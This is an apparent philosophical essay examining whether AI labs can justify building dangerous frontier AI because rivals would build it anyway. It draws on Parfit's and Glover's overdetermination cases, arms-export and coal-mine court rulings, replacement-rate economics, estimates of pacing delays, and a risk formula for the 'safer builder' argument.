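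The counterfactual account is much less plausible when two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more actual causes are each enough to produce the outcome. If the first assassin had not fired, the man would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the first assassin did not harm him. The same is true of the second. The account therefore implies that nobody harmed the man and, given premise 3, that nobody did anything wrong.

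In another version, the first assassin tricks the man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, the second assassin kills him painlessly. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced later. The second assassin shortened the man's life by a few minutes but spared him a painful death, and so did not make him worse off overall. The poisoner did not make him worse off either, because the second assassin would have killed him anyway.

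Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the assassins did nothing wrong, and hardly anyone would disagree. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general principle. This doesn't show that AI labs act wrongly, because philosophers disagree about why the premise is false, and the corrections they propose have different implications for labs.

### Causes, baselines and wrongs without harm

One repair is to say that a person can cause a death that would have happened anyway. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, explains how, using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. We ask whether the poisoned man would have died at the same time and in the same way without the second assassin's shot, rather than whether he would still have died that evening. He would have died differently, so the second assassin caused his death and the poisoner did not. We have to apply the test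 with some common sense, because a breeze that nudged the bullet also slightly changed how the man died, and we would not say that the breeze killed him.

By this standard, a lab whose system killed everyone would have caused the catastrophe even if a rival's system was going to do the same a month later. But causation is a poor guide to wrongdoing. *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft (Parfit 1988), describes a traveller about to cross a desert. One person poisons his water bottle, another then punctures it, and he dies of thirst. The poisoner did something terrible but did not cause the death. And if the person who punctured the bottle is a killer merely because the traveller died at a different time and in a different way, then a doctor who saves a patient's life is a killer too, since the patient will die later and of something else.

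Another repair changes the baseline by comparing the man's fate with how he would have fared if nobody had wronged him, rather than with what the other assassin would have done to him. On this baseline, both bullets harmed him. The difficulty is that Jim then harms the captive he shoots as badly as a murderer would, since the captive would have lived if the captain had behaved decently. A supporter of this baseline can answer that Jim harms the captive but is justified because he saves nineteen others. That answer doesn't help the no-difference version of the defence, because a lab that merely does what its rival would have done saves nobody.

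Some acts may be wrong even if they leave no one worse off. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses a variation on Jim's case by the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. The soldier plans to kill only one villager. If Jim kills the villager for him, the soldier will give Jim some jelly beans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, since he would have died anyway, yet Tadros thinks it "surely wrong for Jim to kill". *What Is an Excuse* (2018) suggests a general reason: people cannot justify some conduct to those who suffer from it, even when it does as much good to others.

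The jelly beans are a clear counterexample to premise 3, but Jim, unlike an AI developer, needs the harm to happen. Christensen points out that Jim has to kill the villager to get his reward, whereas an arms dealer's plan would succeed even if rebels blew up the weapons just after delivery. AI developers are even less like Jim, since a catastrophe would ruin their plans. They would be risking people's lives rather than setting out to end them, and it is harder to say whether that is wrong when someone else would take the same risk.

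### Glover's defence of the premise

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, argued that an act that truly makes no difference to the outcome is not wrong, but that far fewer acts qualify than people suppose. He saw that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same defence as a chemist in a weapons laboratory. But he judged acts by their consequences, and he thought the argument very hard to refute for anyone who does so.

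Glover's strategy was to look for differences that people overlook. Some people fall for a size illusion. They dismiss a donation as trivial because a famine is so large, even though, if it saves one person's life, the number of people it doesn't save is irrelevant. Others confuse two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold: if one candidate has 1,000 votes, a rival with 999 loses and one with 1,001 wins, and any vote beyond that changes nothing. Using an electric heater in a power shortage, by contrast, might prolong the shortage for everyone by a hundredth of a second, which is a real effect but too small to notice. He called the point at which people begin to notice such effects a discrimination threshold.

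Glover illustrated the mistake with a village where 100 people are eating lunch. One week, 100 armed bandits arrive and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week they return with moral qualms. Each bowl contains 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). Together they have taken 100 × 100 = 10,000 beans, and every villager has lost a whole lunch.

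Glover answered the bandit case with what he called the principle of divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. If 100 such acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls, each holding 100 beans, does each villager a hundredth of the harm of stealing a lunch. Together these harms equal one stolen lunch, so he is responsible for as much harm as he was the week before, when he stole a whole lunch from one villager.

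The principle doesn't help with the assassins, because the man still dies if one of them stays at home, whereas every villager keeps a bean if one bandit does. Dividing up the total also gave the wrong answer about the miners, where each of the five rescuers seemed to have saved 20 lives. Parfit later illustrated the difference with a cart that will take water to wounded men in a desert. Many people each have a pint to pour in. If the cart has room, each pint gives every man a few more drops. If it is already full, another pint only makes it overflow, and the no-difference version assumes a case like this.

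Some people would instead ask the bandits, "What if everyone did that?" Glover did not think this question was any better. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that it has to include the relevant circumstances. The chemist should therefore ask what would happen if everyone took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as when we consider the chemist alone. Leaving the circumstances out may lead to worse results, since a country that ignored how others would respond might disarm and be destroyed.

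Glover's better reply to the chemist appealed to side effects. The chemist could do useful research elsewhere, which the other candidates might not have bothered to do. Refusing on principle might slightly change his colleagues' attitudes. If he took the job and worked slowly on purpose, he would have to deceive people every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Glover conceded that these reasons don't always apply, and that taking the job may be right if the chemist is obscure, has a large family to support and has hardly any chance of other work, a situation very close to George's.

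Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. For example, people sell a currency because others are selling it, or desert a small political party because it did badly in the last election. Nobody can predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will move, so anyone who cares about consequences should allow for the chance of starting one. A company that begins building frontier AI may give others a reason to hurry, even if they were already building it. Glover's view therefore allows the no-difference version of the argument in principle, but labs could rarely show that it applied to them.

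### Parfit's group principle

Parfit accepted in 1984 that neither assassin harmed the man. But he argued that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The two assassins together killed the man, since he would have lived if both had acted differently.

Parfit limited the group to the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the killing, because the man would also have lived if both assassins and Astaire had all acted differently.

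This limit matters in another of Parfit's cases, in which an assassin has poisoned a man who will soon die in pain. A bystander can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. She does it because he is dying anyway. If the assassin had not poisoned him, she would not have killed him and he would have lived, so the smallest group contains only the assassin. Parfit thought the bystander did what she ought to do.

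There isn't always one smallest group. Suppose all five rescuers stand on the platform, although four would be enough. If any two of them had stayed away, the miners would have drowned. There are ten such pairs, and we have no reason to pick one as the group that saved the miners, when really all five did. Parfit acknowledged that his rule needed a further claim to deal with this. The same problem could come up with AI. If a catastrophe happens only when at least two labs are racing, and three are, any two could have prevented it by stopping, so there are three smallest groups and no way to choose among them.

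Parfit judges whether a single act harms someone by what would have happened without it. Petersson objects that the pair of shootings fails this test too. If the assassins had not *both* fired, one might have fired alone, and the man would still be dead. Petersson thinks that if each assassin acted wrongly, it is because his act tended to cause the death, not because he belonged to a group.

In his 1988 draft, Parfit withdrew the principle, writing that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the assassins act wrongly together but that, judged by all the facts, neither acts wrongly individually. Each may still act wrongly given what he has reason to believe. For example, an assassin who doesn't know about the other expects to kill a man who would otherwise live. If the two agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. In the hardest case, they had no agreement but each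 was certain that the other would fire. Parfit suggested that neither then does wrong by consequentialist standards, though their motives may deserve blame.

However, the draft also contains a strong argument against the no-difference version of the defence. Parfit considered cases where stopping can't make the outcome worse and would make it better if enough others stopped too. He argued that a consequentialist in such a case ought to stop if there is "the slightest chance" that enough others will. A lab that relies only on the no-difference version accepts that its stopping would make things no worse, so to justify continuing it would have to be certain that its rivals would carry on. Parfit allowed that the answer can change if stopping alone would make the outcome even slightly worse, and the safer-builder version claims that it would make the outcome much worse.

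### Idle replacements and active rivals

The zealot who wants George's job will do the work only if George refuses it, whereas an AI lab's rivals are already building frontier AI. This difference determines how Parfit's 1984 principle applies, though it matters little to people who use the defence, since someone else will do the work either way.

If George's research leads to a weapon, the zealot has taken no part in it, so there is no set of harmful acts to which both men contributed. The group principle therefore gives no reason to call George's work wrong, and the weapon would have existed without him. But if several labs are building systems that could each cause a catastrophe, they are like the assassins who fired together. No lab could prevent the catastrophe by itself, but all of them together could, so each belongs to the group. This is a problem for the labs, because their best evidence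 for premise 1, that rivals are already at work, is also evidence that they belong to such a group.

A lab might still fall outside the group that does harm, as the bystander did. Suppose it would stop if its rival stopped, while the rival would carry on regardless. The rival could then prevent the catastrophe alone, so it is the smallest group that could, and the first lab is not a member. If each would stop when the other did, either could prevent the catastrophe by stopping first, and on the counterfactual account both do harm by carrying on. So a lab that really would stop if its rivals did has a better answer to Parfit than one that merely says its rivals won't stop.

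When rival labs are all building at once, each can also add to the total risk, which doesn't happen if a rival would build only as a replacement. Suppose that each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If one lab stops, it falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The third lab therefore adds 8.1 percentage points to the risk, even though the others would build the technology without it. If the labs all share the same unsolved problem, so that either all of their systems would be disastrous or none would, the total risk is 10% whether or not one lab stops. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If so, the counterfactual account is enough to show that the third lab acts wrongly, unless its presence makes the others safer.

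Assuming that replacement is certain and no safer, the main accounts have these implications:

| Account | George, whose replacement is idle | A lab whose rivals are already building |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm, one act at a time | Not wrong | Not wrong, unless it adds to the total risk |
| Glover's version, with shares and side effects | Not wrong if the side effects don't count against it | Rarely permissible, because of added risk and spirals |
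| Causing without making a difference | Wrong if his weapon kills people, unless justified | Wrong if its system causes the catastrophe, unless justified |
| Baseline that leaves out other people's wrongs | Wrong, unless justified | Wrong, unless justified |
| Parfit's group principle of 1984 | Not wrong | Wrong, unless it would stop if its rivals did |
| Wrongs that need no harm | Depends on his aims and on what he owes the victims | Depends on whether it may impose the risk at all |

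The group principle gives surprising weight to whether the replacement has started work. If the zealot had begun his own research in a garage the day before, George would join a harmful group by taking the job, though this would make no difference to the people who might breathe the gas. In *Overdetermined Atrocities*, a study of causation in war-crimes trials, Stewart (2012) warns that the distinction between overdetermined and pre-empted harm is harder to justify than it appears. The principle is a good reason to condemn labs that build alongside one another, but if it is wrong to work on chemical weapons when someone else is waiting for the job, one of the other accounts has to explain why.

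### Arms exports

In September 2014, police in Hong Kong fired tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British firm had supplied the gas with its government's approval. Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument. UN experts accused the arms dealer Viktor Bout of supplying both sides in Angola's civil war. He made the same argument after an American court convicted him over another deal. Stewart quotes him as saying, "If I didn't do it, someone else would."

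Christensen grants that a sale might make no material difference, but he thinks sellers can seldom know this. It would require a rival supplier willing to sell the same weapons in the same quantities, at the same time and for the same price. If Britain sells more cheaply than America, for example, the buyer has money left over for more weapons. Buyers usually have some reason to prefer one supplier to another, so he thinks a seller should presume that the sale will make a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. In July 2015, Britain issued a licence for unlimited sales of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong, and a government that doesn't know how much it is selling can't claim that the amount makes no difference.

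Christensen also distinguishes exporters who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference from those who would sell either way. He doubts that any of the first kind exist. An exporter that wanted to prove it was the first kind could give much of the proceeds to the protesters.

Christensen's main argument depends on the difference between selling tear gas and offering to sell it. If Britain sells the gas, America doesn't, so one sale replaces another. But both countries can offer to sell it and invite the buyer to their arms fairs, and the victims can reasonably take each offer as a sign that the country making it cares little about them. Christensen calls this injury an *expressed harm*. Each offer adds to it, so some of the harm would not have happened anyway. He admits that this doesn't settle whether a sale is wrong, because the expressed harm is small compared with the harm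 the gas does. The distinction between acts that replace one another and acts that add up is more useful for AI. A lab that wins a customer takes one from its rival, but a lab that trains a dangerous model adds to the number of dangerous models even if its rival trains one too.

Courts haven't solved the problem either. Stewart reports that international tribunals don't require that an accomplice's help was indispensable, only that it "made a difference", a phrase he thinks means very little.

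### Responsibility for the inevitable

A developer might concede all this and still say that nobody can be responsible for what they could not have prevented. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, give one case that counts against this claim and one that supports it. In the first, Sam decides, for bad reasons of his own, to murder the mayor. His friend Jack is afraid that Sam will lose his nerve, and has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will make him go through with it if he wavers. Sam doesn't waver, and the device does nothing. He could not have prevented the mayor's death, but he is responsible for it. In the second, Joan sees a missile that someone else has launched at Washington. She can't stop it from hitting the city, but she deflects it towards a less populous district. She is responsible for where in the city it lands, but not for its hitting Washington.

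To tell such cases apart, they consider what would have happened if the person had acted differently and any back-up that was in fact inactive had stayed inactive. If Sam doesn't shoot and the device stays off, the mayor lives. But if Joan does nothing, the missile still hits Washington, because it was already in the air. They judge each of two assassins who fire at once as if the other hadn't fired, and so hold both responsible.

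By this test George is like Sam, because there would be no weapon if neither he nor the zealot worked on it. A lab would prefer to be like Joan, doing its best with a disaster already on its way. But a rival that is training models can still stop, and it hasn't yet released the model that would kill everybody, so it is like a missile that hasn't been launched. Fischer and Ravizza admit that their idea of a triggering event is vague at the edges, and they leave unclear how far along a rival must be before it counts.

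Two labs that both refuse to stop resemble the workers in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* (Sartorio 2004). A chemical plant will explode unless two workers in different rooms each press a button at the same moment. They have no time to talk, and both keep reading their magazines instead. Neither could have prevented the explosion alone, but Sartorio argues that each is responsible for it, because otherwise their two wrongs would cancel out. She then replaces one worker with a machine that jams. The remaining worker is still responsible for not trying, but no longer for the explosion. If Sartorio is right, a lab can't excuse itself by pointing to its rivals' recklessness, as it might by pointing to a mechanical fault.

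Sam didn't know about Jack's device, whereas AI developers know about their rivals. *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable* (Levy 2002) argues that someone who knows about the back-up and what it would do "might be excused", even though she acts of her own free will. Similarly, Fischer and Ravizza don't hold people responsible for an outcome that they bring about solely because they believe they can't prevent it. Few AI developers act solely for that reason, since most also want the pay, the scientific achievement or the benefits of AI.

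Levy's exception is an excuse, so it affects how much blame someone deserves, not whether the act is wrong. Knowing about a back-up can also be evidence that an act will make no difference, but this helps to justify the act only if premise 3 is true and making no difference is enough to make an act permissible. An engineer who knows that ten others would take her place may therefore deserve less blame than Sam and still be doing something she ought to stop.

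## How much of a lab's work others would do if it stopped

Premise 1 of the replaceability defence is that someone else will build the technology if I don't. George's zealot would have done all of George's work and more, but when a company stops work, its rivals usually take over only part of it. The coal industry helps show how large that part might be, because ministers and mining companies have used the same defence for decades and courts have ruled on it.

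### Coal and the replacement rate

Tanya Plibersek, then Australia's environment minister, relied on the defence that others would supply the coal anyway when opponents took her to court for approving two export coal mines. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, went further, saying that other countries would replace Australian coal with dirtier coal and so raise global emissions. Critics call this the "drug dealer's defence", and an article in The Conversation, which publishes academics' writing for the public, tests it with textbook economics.

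When a mine closes, coal becomes scarcer and its price rises. Other mines then dig more, and customers buy less. Economists measure these responses as elasticities. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which other producers increase their output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers change their purchases in response to the same rise. It is normally negative, so d stands for its size.

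The extra coal from other mines and the cut in purchases must together equal the coal that the closed mine no longer supplies. For a small supplier in a competitive market, the share that nobody replaces is therefore about

d / (s + d)

and the replacement rate is the rest, s / (s + d). Suppose that d is 0.5, s is 2, and a mine that produces 1% of the world's coal closes. The price rises by 1 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.4%. Other mines produce 2 × 0.4 = 0.8% more, and buyers burn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2% less. Rivals replace 80% of the mine's coal, and the other 20% stays in the ground.

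Replacement is complete only if buyers will pay any price, or if rivals can supply as much as anyone wants without charging more. Street drug dealing comes close to the second case. It takes little skill and pays better than the minimum wage, so when the police arrest one dealer, another soon takes over. Coal mines have different costs, so whoever replaces a low-cost Australian mine will probably need a higher price. The Conversation's article adds that most global banks and insurers now refuse to back new coal, which should make replacement harder in the long run. The article gives good reason to think that replacement is incomplete, but it doesn't estimate what share of the coal would go unreplaced.

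Albanese's argument is the coal version of the safer-builder argument, and it depends on how much dirtier rivals' coal is as well as how much they would replace. If rivals replaced 80 of every 100 tonnes, closing the Australian mine would increase total emissions only if their coal emitted over 25% more carbon dioxide per tonne.

### Coal in court

Queensland's courts at first accepted this defence for the Alpha mine in the Galilee Basin, which was to produce more than 30 million tonnes of coal a year for at least three decades. Jo-Anne Bragg, a lawyer whose organisation opposed the mine, said the lower courts had put its climate harm at zero by assuming that another mine would do the same damage. In New Matilda's *Coast And Country Leads Court Challenge To Coal Industry’s ‘Drug Dealers Defence’*, she compares this with ignoring the water pollution from a planned sewage works because somebody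 might build an equally dirty one elsewhere. The Court of Appeal dismissed the challenge in 2016.

Six years later, the state's Land Court recommended against another mine in the same basin, proposed by Waratah Coal. According to the law firm Carter Newell's summary, *Queensland Land Court Considers Scope 3 Emissions and Human Rights Impacts*, the company accepted that emissions from burning its coal overseas were relevant to the public interest, but argued that the mine would make no real difference to climate change. It also argued that refusing the mine would be worse for the climate, because the mine's coal would displace dirtier coal.

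Kingham, president of the Land Court of Queensland, rejected both arguments in *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (2022). She found that any coal the mine displaced would most likely be of similar quality. This is a good answer to the claim about dirtier coal, but it doesn't show that the mine would add to emissions, since displacing an equal amount of similar coal would leave them unchanged. The Conversation's *This case has made legal history* reports that she also saw a real prospect that the mine would not stay viable for its planned life. This weakens the no-difference argument more, because that argument assumes buyers will want the same amount of coal whatever happens.

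Both sides agreed that burning the mine's coal would release 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a fifth of the coal were not replaced, as in the invented example above, refusing the mine would prevent about 316 million tonnes of emissions. Kingham could only recommend refusing the mine, but Resources Review's *Waratah Coal drops appeal against Land Court refusal for Galilee project* reports that Waratah later withdrew its appeal.

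Her judgment lists two earlier cases in which courts had rejected the defence. In *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a government agency had assumed that other mines would supply the same coal if it refused four leases in Wyoming. An American appeals court found that the agency had no evidence for this assumption, which contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), an Australian judge also rejected something close to premise 3. He held that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine elsewhere might have the same one.

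The outcomes of the coal cases depended largely on evidence, and an AI lab that uses the defence should have to meet the same standard. It would need to say which rivals would take over its work, how much of it they would do and how soon.

### Dates instead of tonnes

The coal formula does not apply directly to AI. It assumes a small supplier, whereas a frontier lab is one of a handful. More importantly, the harm from coal grows with every tonne, while the catastrophe that AI developers fear would come from a system above a certain level of ability. Once a company has trained such a system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. If one lab stops, that mainly changes when somebody first trains such a system.

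Suppose lab A would train a given system in 24 months and lab B in 27. If A stops and B carries on as before, the system arrives three months later. If B stops instead, the date doesn't change.

But B's speed may depend on whether A is still working. If B works 10% more slowly without A's research to borrow or A's competition to push it, it takes 27 / 0.9 = 30 months, and A's exit delays the system by six months. If B hires A's researchers, wins its customers and ends up working 5% faster, it takes about 25.7 months, and the delay is less than two months. If B works more than 12.5% faster, the system is finished sooner than if A had stayed.

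Delaying a catastrophe by a few months changes the outcome even if the catastrophe is coming anyway, because people get to live through those months. If a system is going to kill everyone, a two-day delay gives eight billion people a total of about 44 million more years of life. With a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, the expected gain is still 4.4 million years. The change is not always good, since AI might also bring new medicines, and some people would die waiting for them.

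### How labs speed one another up

Amodei wants Anthropic to lead because other companies are then more likely to copy its safety practices, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, the field would move more slowly without a leader like Anthropic, unless another lab sped it up just as much. His admission is hard to reconcile with the no-difference version of the defence.

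A lab can speed up its rivals by publishing its methods, since they can copy techniques that make models more capable as easily as they can copy safety techniques.

Rivals can also learn from a lab's products through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing down the whole American industry would also slow down Chinese companies, because they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. If only one American lab stopped, Chinese companies could still distil from the others, so they would be set back only by as much as that lab was ahead of the other American labs.

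A lab can put competitive pressure on others even if they copy nothing from it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't say how much of that pressure comes from any one lab, and if three companies are racing, the other two may race almost as hard after the third leaves.

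A lab that closes also frees resources for its rivals. Its researchers need jobs, its customers need another supplier, and its investors have money to put elsewhere. The computing power it used can become available too. A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that xAI sells a large part of its computing power to Anthropic. If Anthropic no longer needed it, xAI could use it to train its own models or sell it to another lab.

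How many resources a lab frees for rivals depends on how it stops. If it goes bankrupt, rivals can pick up nearly everything. If it stops developing more powerful models but keeps its researchers and chips for safety work, rivals can't use those resources, though some staff and customers will probably leave. A lab that expects rivals to absorb its resources therefore has a reason to stop in a way that leaves them less, and it can't treat the replacement rate as fixed.

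### How close the rivals are

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so they trail the American companies by at least about as much as the best Chinese models do.

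These gaps support premise 1 in a loose sense. If one American lab stopped, another would very probably build something similar, and if all of them stopped, a Chinese company might. If a lab's exit didn't change how fast its rivals moved, the leader's exit would delay the most powerful systems by a few months at most, and the exit of a lab in second or third place would not delay them at all.

A follower's distance behind the leader is a poor measure of how fast it could advance alone. A company that stays six months behind by distilling the leader's models might need much longer to make the same progress without them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a few months' lead in research. More computing power lets a country run more experiments and more AI systems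 that do research, so Parrack expects the advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research. If Parrack is right, Chinese companies would be slow to replace the American industry. Parrack also considers that the advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its computing power and America couldn't.

If one American lab stopped alone, its American rivals would still have their own chips and could buy some of those it gave up, so Parrack's argument doesn't show that a single lab would be hard to replace. Replacement would probably be quick and fairly complete in that case, and slower if the whole American industry stopped. A government deciding whether to slow down every lab in the country therefore can't argue, as a single lab can, that other American labs would do the work anyway.

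### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in so close a race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed.

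The model describes how AI research speeds itself up. Models of this kind track effective compute, which combines the computing power a developer uses in training with the efficiency of its algorithms. Research makes the algorithms more efficient, and the more capable AI that results takes over more of the research. The group uses the model to estimate when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and, later, do nearly all white-collar work. The inputs are uncertain, so the results are medians, and the true delay could be quite different.

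The estimate is so small partly because, as Lifland notes, Anthropic did not stop its research and development. During the six weeks, its staff could still run experiments, improve their algorithms and further train existing models, with help from the best models they already had. The January run could then use better methods than a November run would have, making up some of the lost time. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a related weakness in a plan by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested common limits on how well base models may predict text, but acknowledged that these would not account for advances made outside pretraining.

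Measures that restrict the research itself have larger effects. Amodei proposes a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this proposal with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and finds that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

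| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
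| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI | Larsen and Dean |

The estimated two or three days are 5 to 7% of Anthropic's 42-day delay, which shows how little one late training run matters while research continues. This doesn't mean that rivals would replace the other 93 to 95% of Anthropic's work if it stopped. Anthropic did not withdraw, and it could recover much of the lost time itself, even if no rival did anything differently. Nor does the estimate show that Anthropic is hard to replace.

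To estimate Anthropic's replacement rate, a forecaster would have to remove the whole company from the model, including its research, its effect on rivals and its demand for chips. They would then need to decide where its staff and customers would go, and compare the date of the first dangerous system with and without Anthropic. The year's delay from Larsen and Dean's cap can't be used for this estimate, because a cap on every company prevents the others from taking over the work.

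Amodei's description of the delay is compatible with Lifland's estimate. A six-week delay could use up a good part of a company's lead over its competitors and still postpone the first dangerous system, whoever builds it, by only two or three days.

### How others might react to a shutdown

All these estimates leave out how politicians, rivals and the public would react if a leading lab stopped, saying it feared killing everyone. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that this reaction could matter more than the lost research. In its scenario, Anthropic stops improving its models' capabilities for three months, puts all its resources into safety, lets outsiders verify this and asks the other labs to do the same. The post reports that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have said in the past that they would stop if others did, and argues that a pause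 would put enormous pressure on both.

As evidence, the author cites what followed when Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal cybersecurity office, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. The author thinks the decision to withhold the model caused more of the reaction than its hacking abilities did. That is hard to establish, because a model good enough at hacking to withhold would worry a cybersecurity official anyway. Her call for an institute is also weak evidence that a rival company would stop its work.

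A permanent shutdown would be a stronger signal than a pause. Companies rarely, if ever, close a business worth billions because they think it might kill everyone. Employees of other labs would have to explain to their families why they were staying, and a government that had dismissed the company's warnings as marketing would find it harder to do so after the company gave up its revenue.

One commenter objects that a unilateral pause is an irreversible move that a lab can make only once, and that it is very unlikely to lead to a global pause. Even if that is true, a small chance of a long delay can add substantially to the expected delay. Suppose a lab's exit would delay dangerous AI by two months through lost research alone, and would also raise the chance of an international agreement by five percentage points. If the agreement would delay dangerous AI by three years, the increased chance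 of reaching it adds 0.05 × 36 = 1.8 months to the expected delay, nearly as much as the lost research does.

The five points have to be an increase over what the chance would be if the lab stayed, and this is the weakest part of the argument for leaving. Lab employees are already asking the American government to support an international effort, and Pachocki proposed common limits while OpenAI was still training models. A lab with a powerful model and a place in the negotiations might do more for an agreement than one that had closed. It might also do less, because politicians can easily ignore a warning from a company that keeps developing AI anyway.

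Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger. A three-month pause would provide some, and the lab would give up less than in a shutdown because it could resume if nobody followed. The post's author thinks Meta, xAI and Chinese companies would be less inclined to join but could not catch up much in three months. Amodei's figures make such limited catching up plausible for the Chinese companies, but less certain for an American rival only a few months behind.

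## When being safer than a rival would justify building dangerous AI

A lab that relies on the safer-builder version of the replaceability defence can admit that leaving the field would delay dangerous AI by some months, and that its own system might kill people. It claims that running this risk is justified as the lesser evil because it prevents a much greater one.

### Four conditions

People use the same kind of justification when they break the law in an emergency. Uniacke (2023), in *In Defence of Necessity*, gives the example of someone who drives on an expired licence to get a badly injured person to hospital. A driver who is merely late for work has no such defence, and neither does one who could have handed the keys to a competent licensed driver. For an AI lab, the conditions are roughly these:

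1. The lab averts a real harm that is much greater than the harm it risks.
2. It has no less harmful way of averting that harm (necessity).
3. The good effects of building, taken together, are great enough to justify the bad ones (proportionality).
4. What the lab does in fact serves to avert the harm.

McMahan explains in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* that most people think the constraint against harming others is stronger than the constraint against letting them suffer the same harm. Someone who harms an innocent person to protect others must therefore prevent substantially more harm than she causes, although some consequentialists would accept any net gain. McMahan also separates necessity from proportionality, which lawyers often conflate. Necessity compares an act with other ways of reaching the same goal, while proportionality compares the act's good effects with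 its bad ones.

An act can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Uniacke's example is the 1884 English trial *Dudley and Stephens*. After a shipwreck, two sailors killed their cabin boy and ate him to keep themselves and another man alive. The jury accepted that the men would otherwise have died before help came, and that the boy, who was unconscious, would have died well before them. The court still refused to call the killing the lesser evil.

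Gardner thought that an arms dealer could cite his competitors' sales in his defense only if he sold arms to prevent those sales. Uniacke is more lenient about motive. On her account, a lawbreaker may be a complete opportunist, provided that she does what someone acting for the right reason would do. A lab that wants the money could therefore still be justified, but it would have to act as if it cared only about the danger from its rival and slow down whenever the rival did, which is hard to do. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would get one first, but they kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested the bomb in July.

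Someone who justifiably harms another person can still owe them something. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) describes a man who rushes to save an infant at the edge of a cliff and knocks down a bystander on the way, bruising his ribs. The man acted rightly, but he owes the bystander an apology or some compensation. If a lab's system killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate. If that didn't happen, the lab would still have exposed everyone to the risk, and might owe them something for that.

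### A worked calculation

Whether building lowers the total risk depends on five quantities:

- r, the chance of disaster if a rival leads
- s, the chance of disaster if the safer lab leads
- q, the chance that building puts the safer lab in the lead
- a, the risk the lab adds by speeding up the whole field
- i, the risk it removes by influencing its rivals

If the lab stays out, the rival leads and the risk is r. If the lab builds, it leads with probability q and the rival leads otherwise, so the risk is qs + (1 − q)r, plus a and minus i. Building therefore changes the risk by

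a − i − q(r − s)

and makes people safer only if the result is negative.

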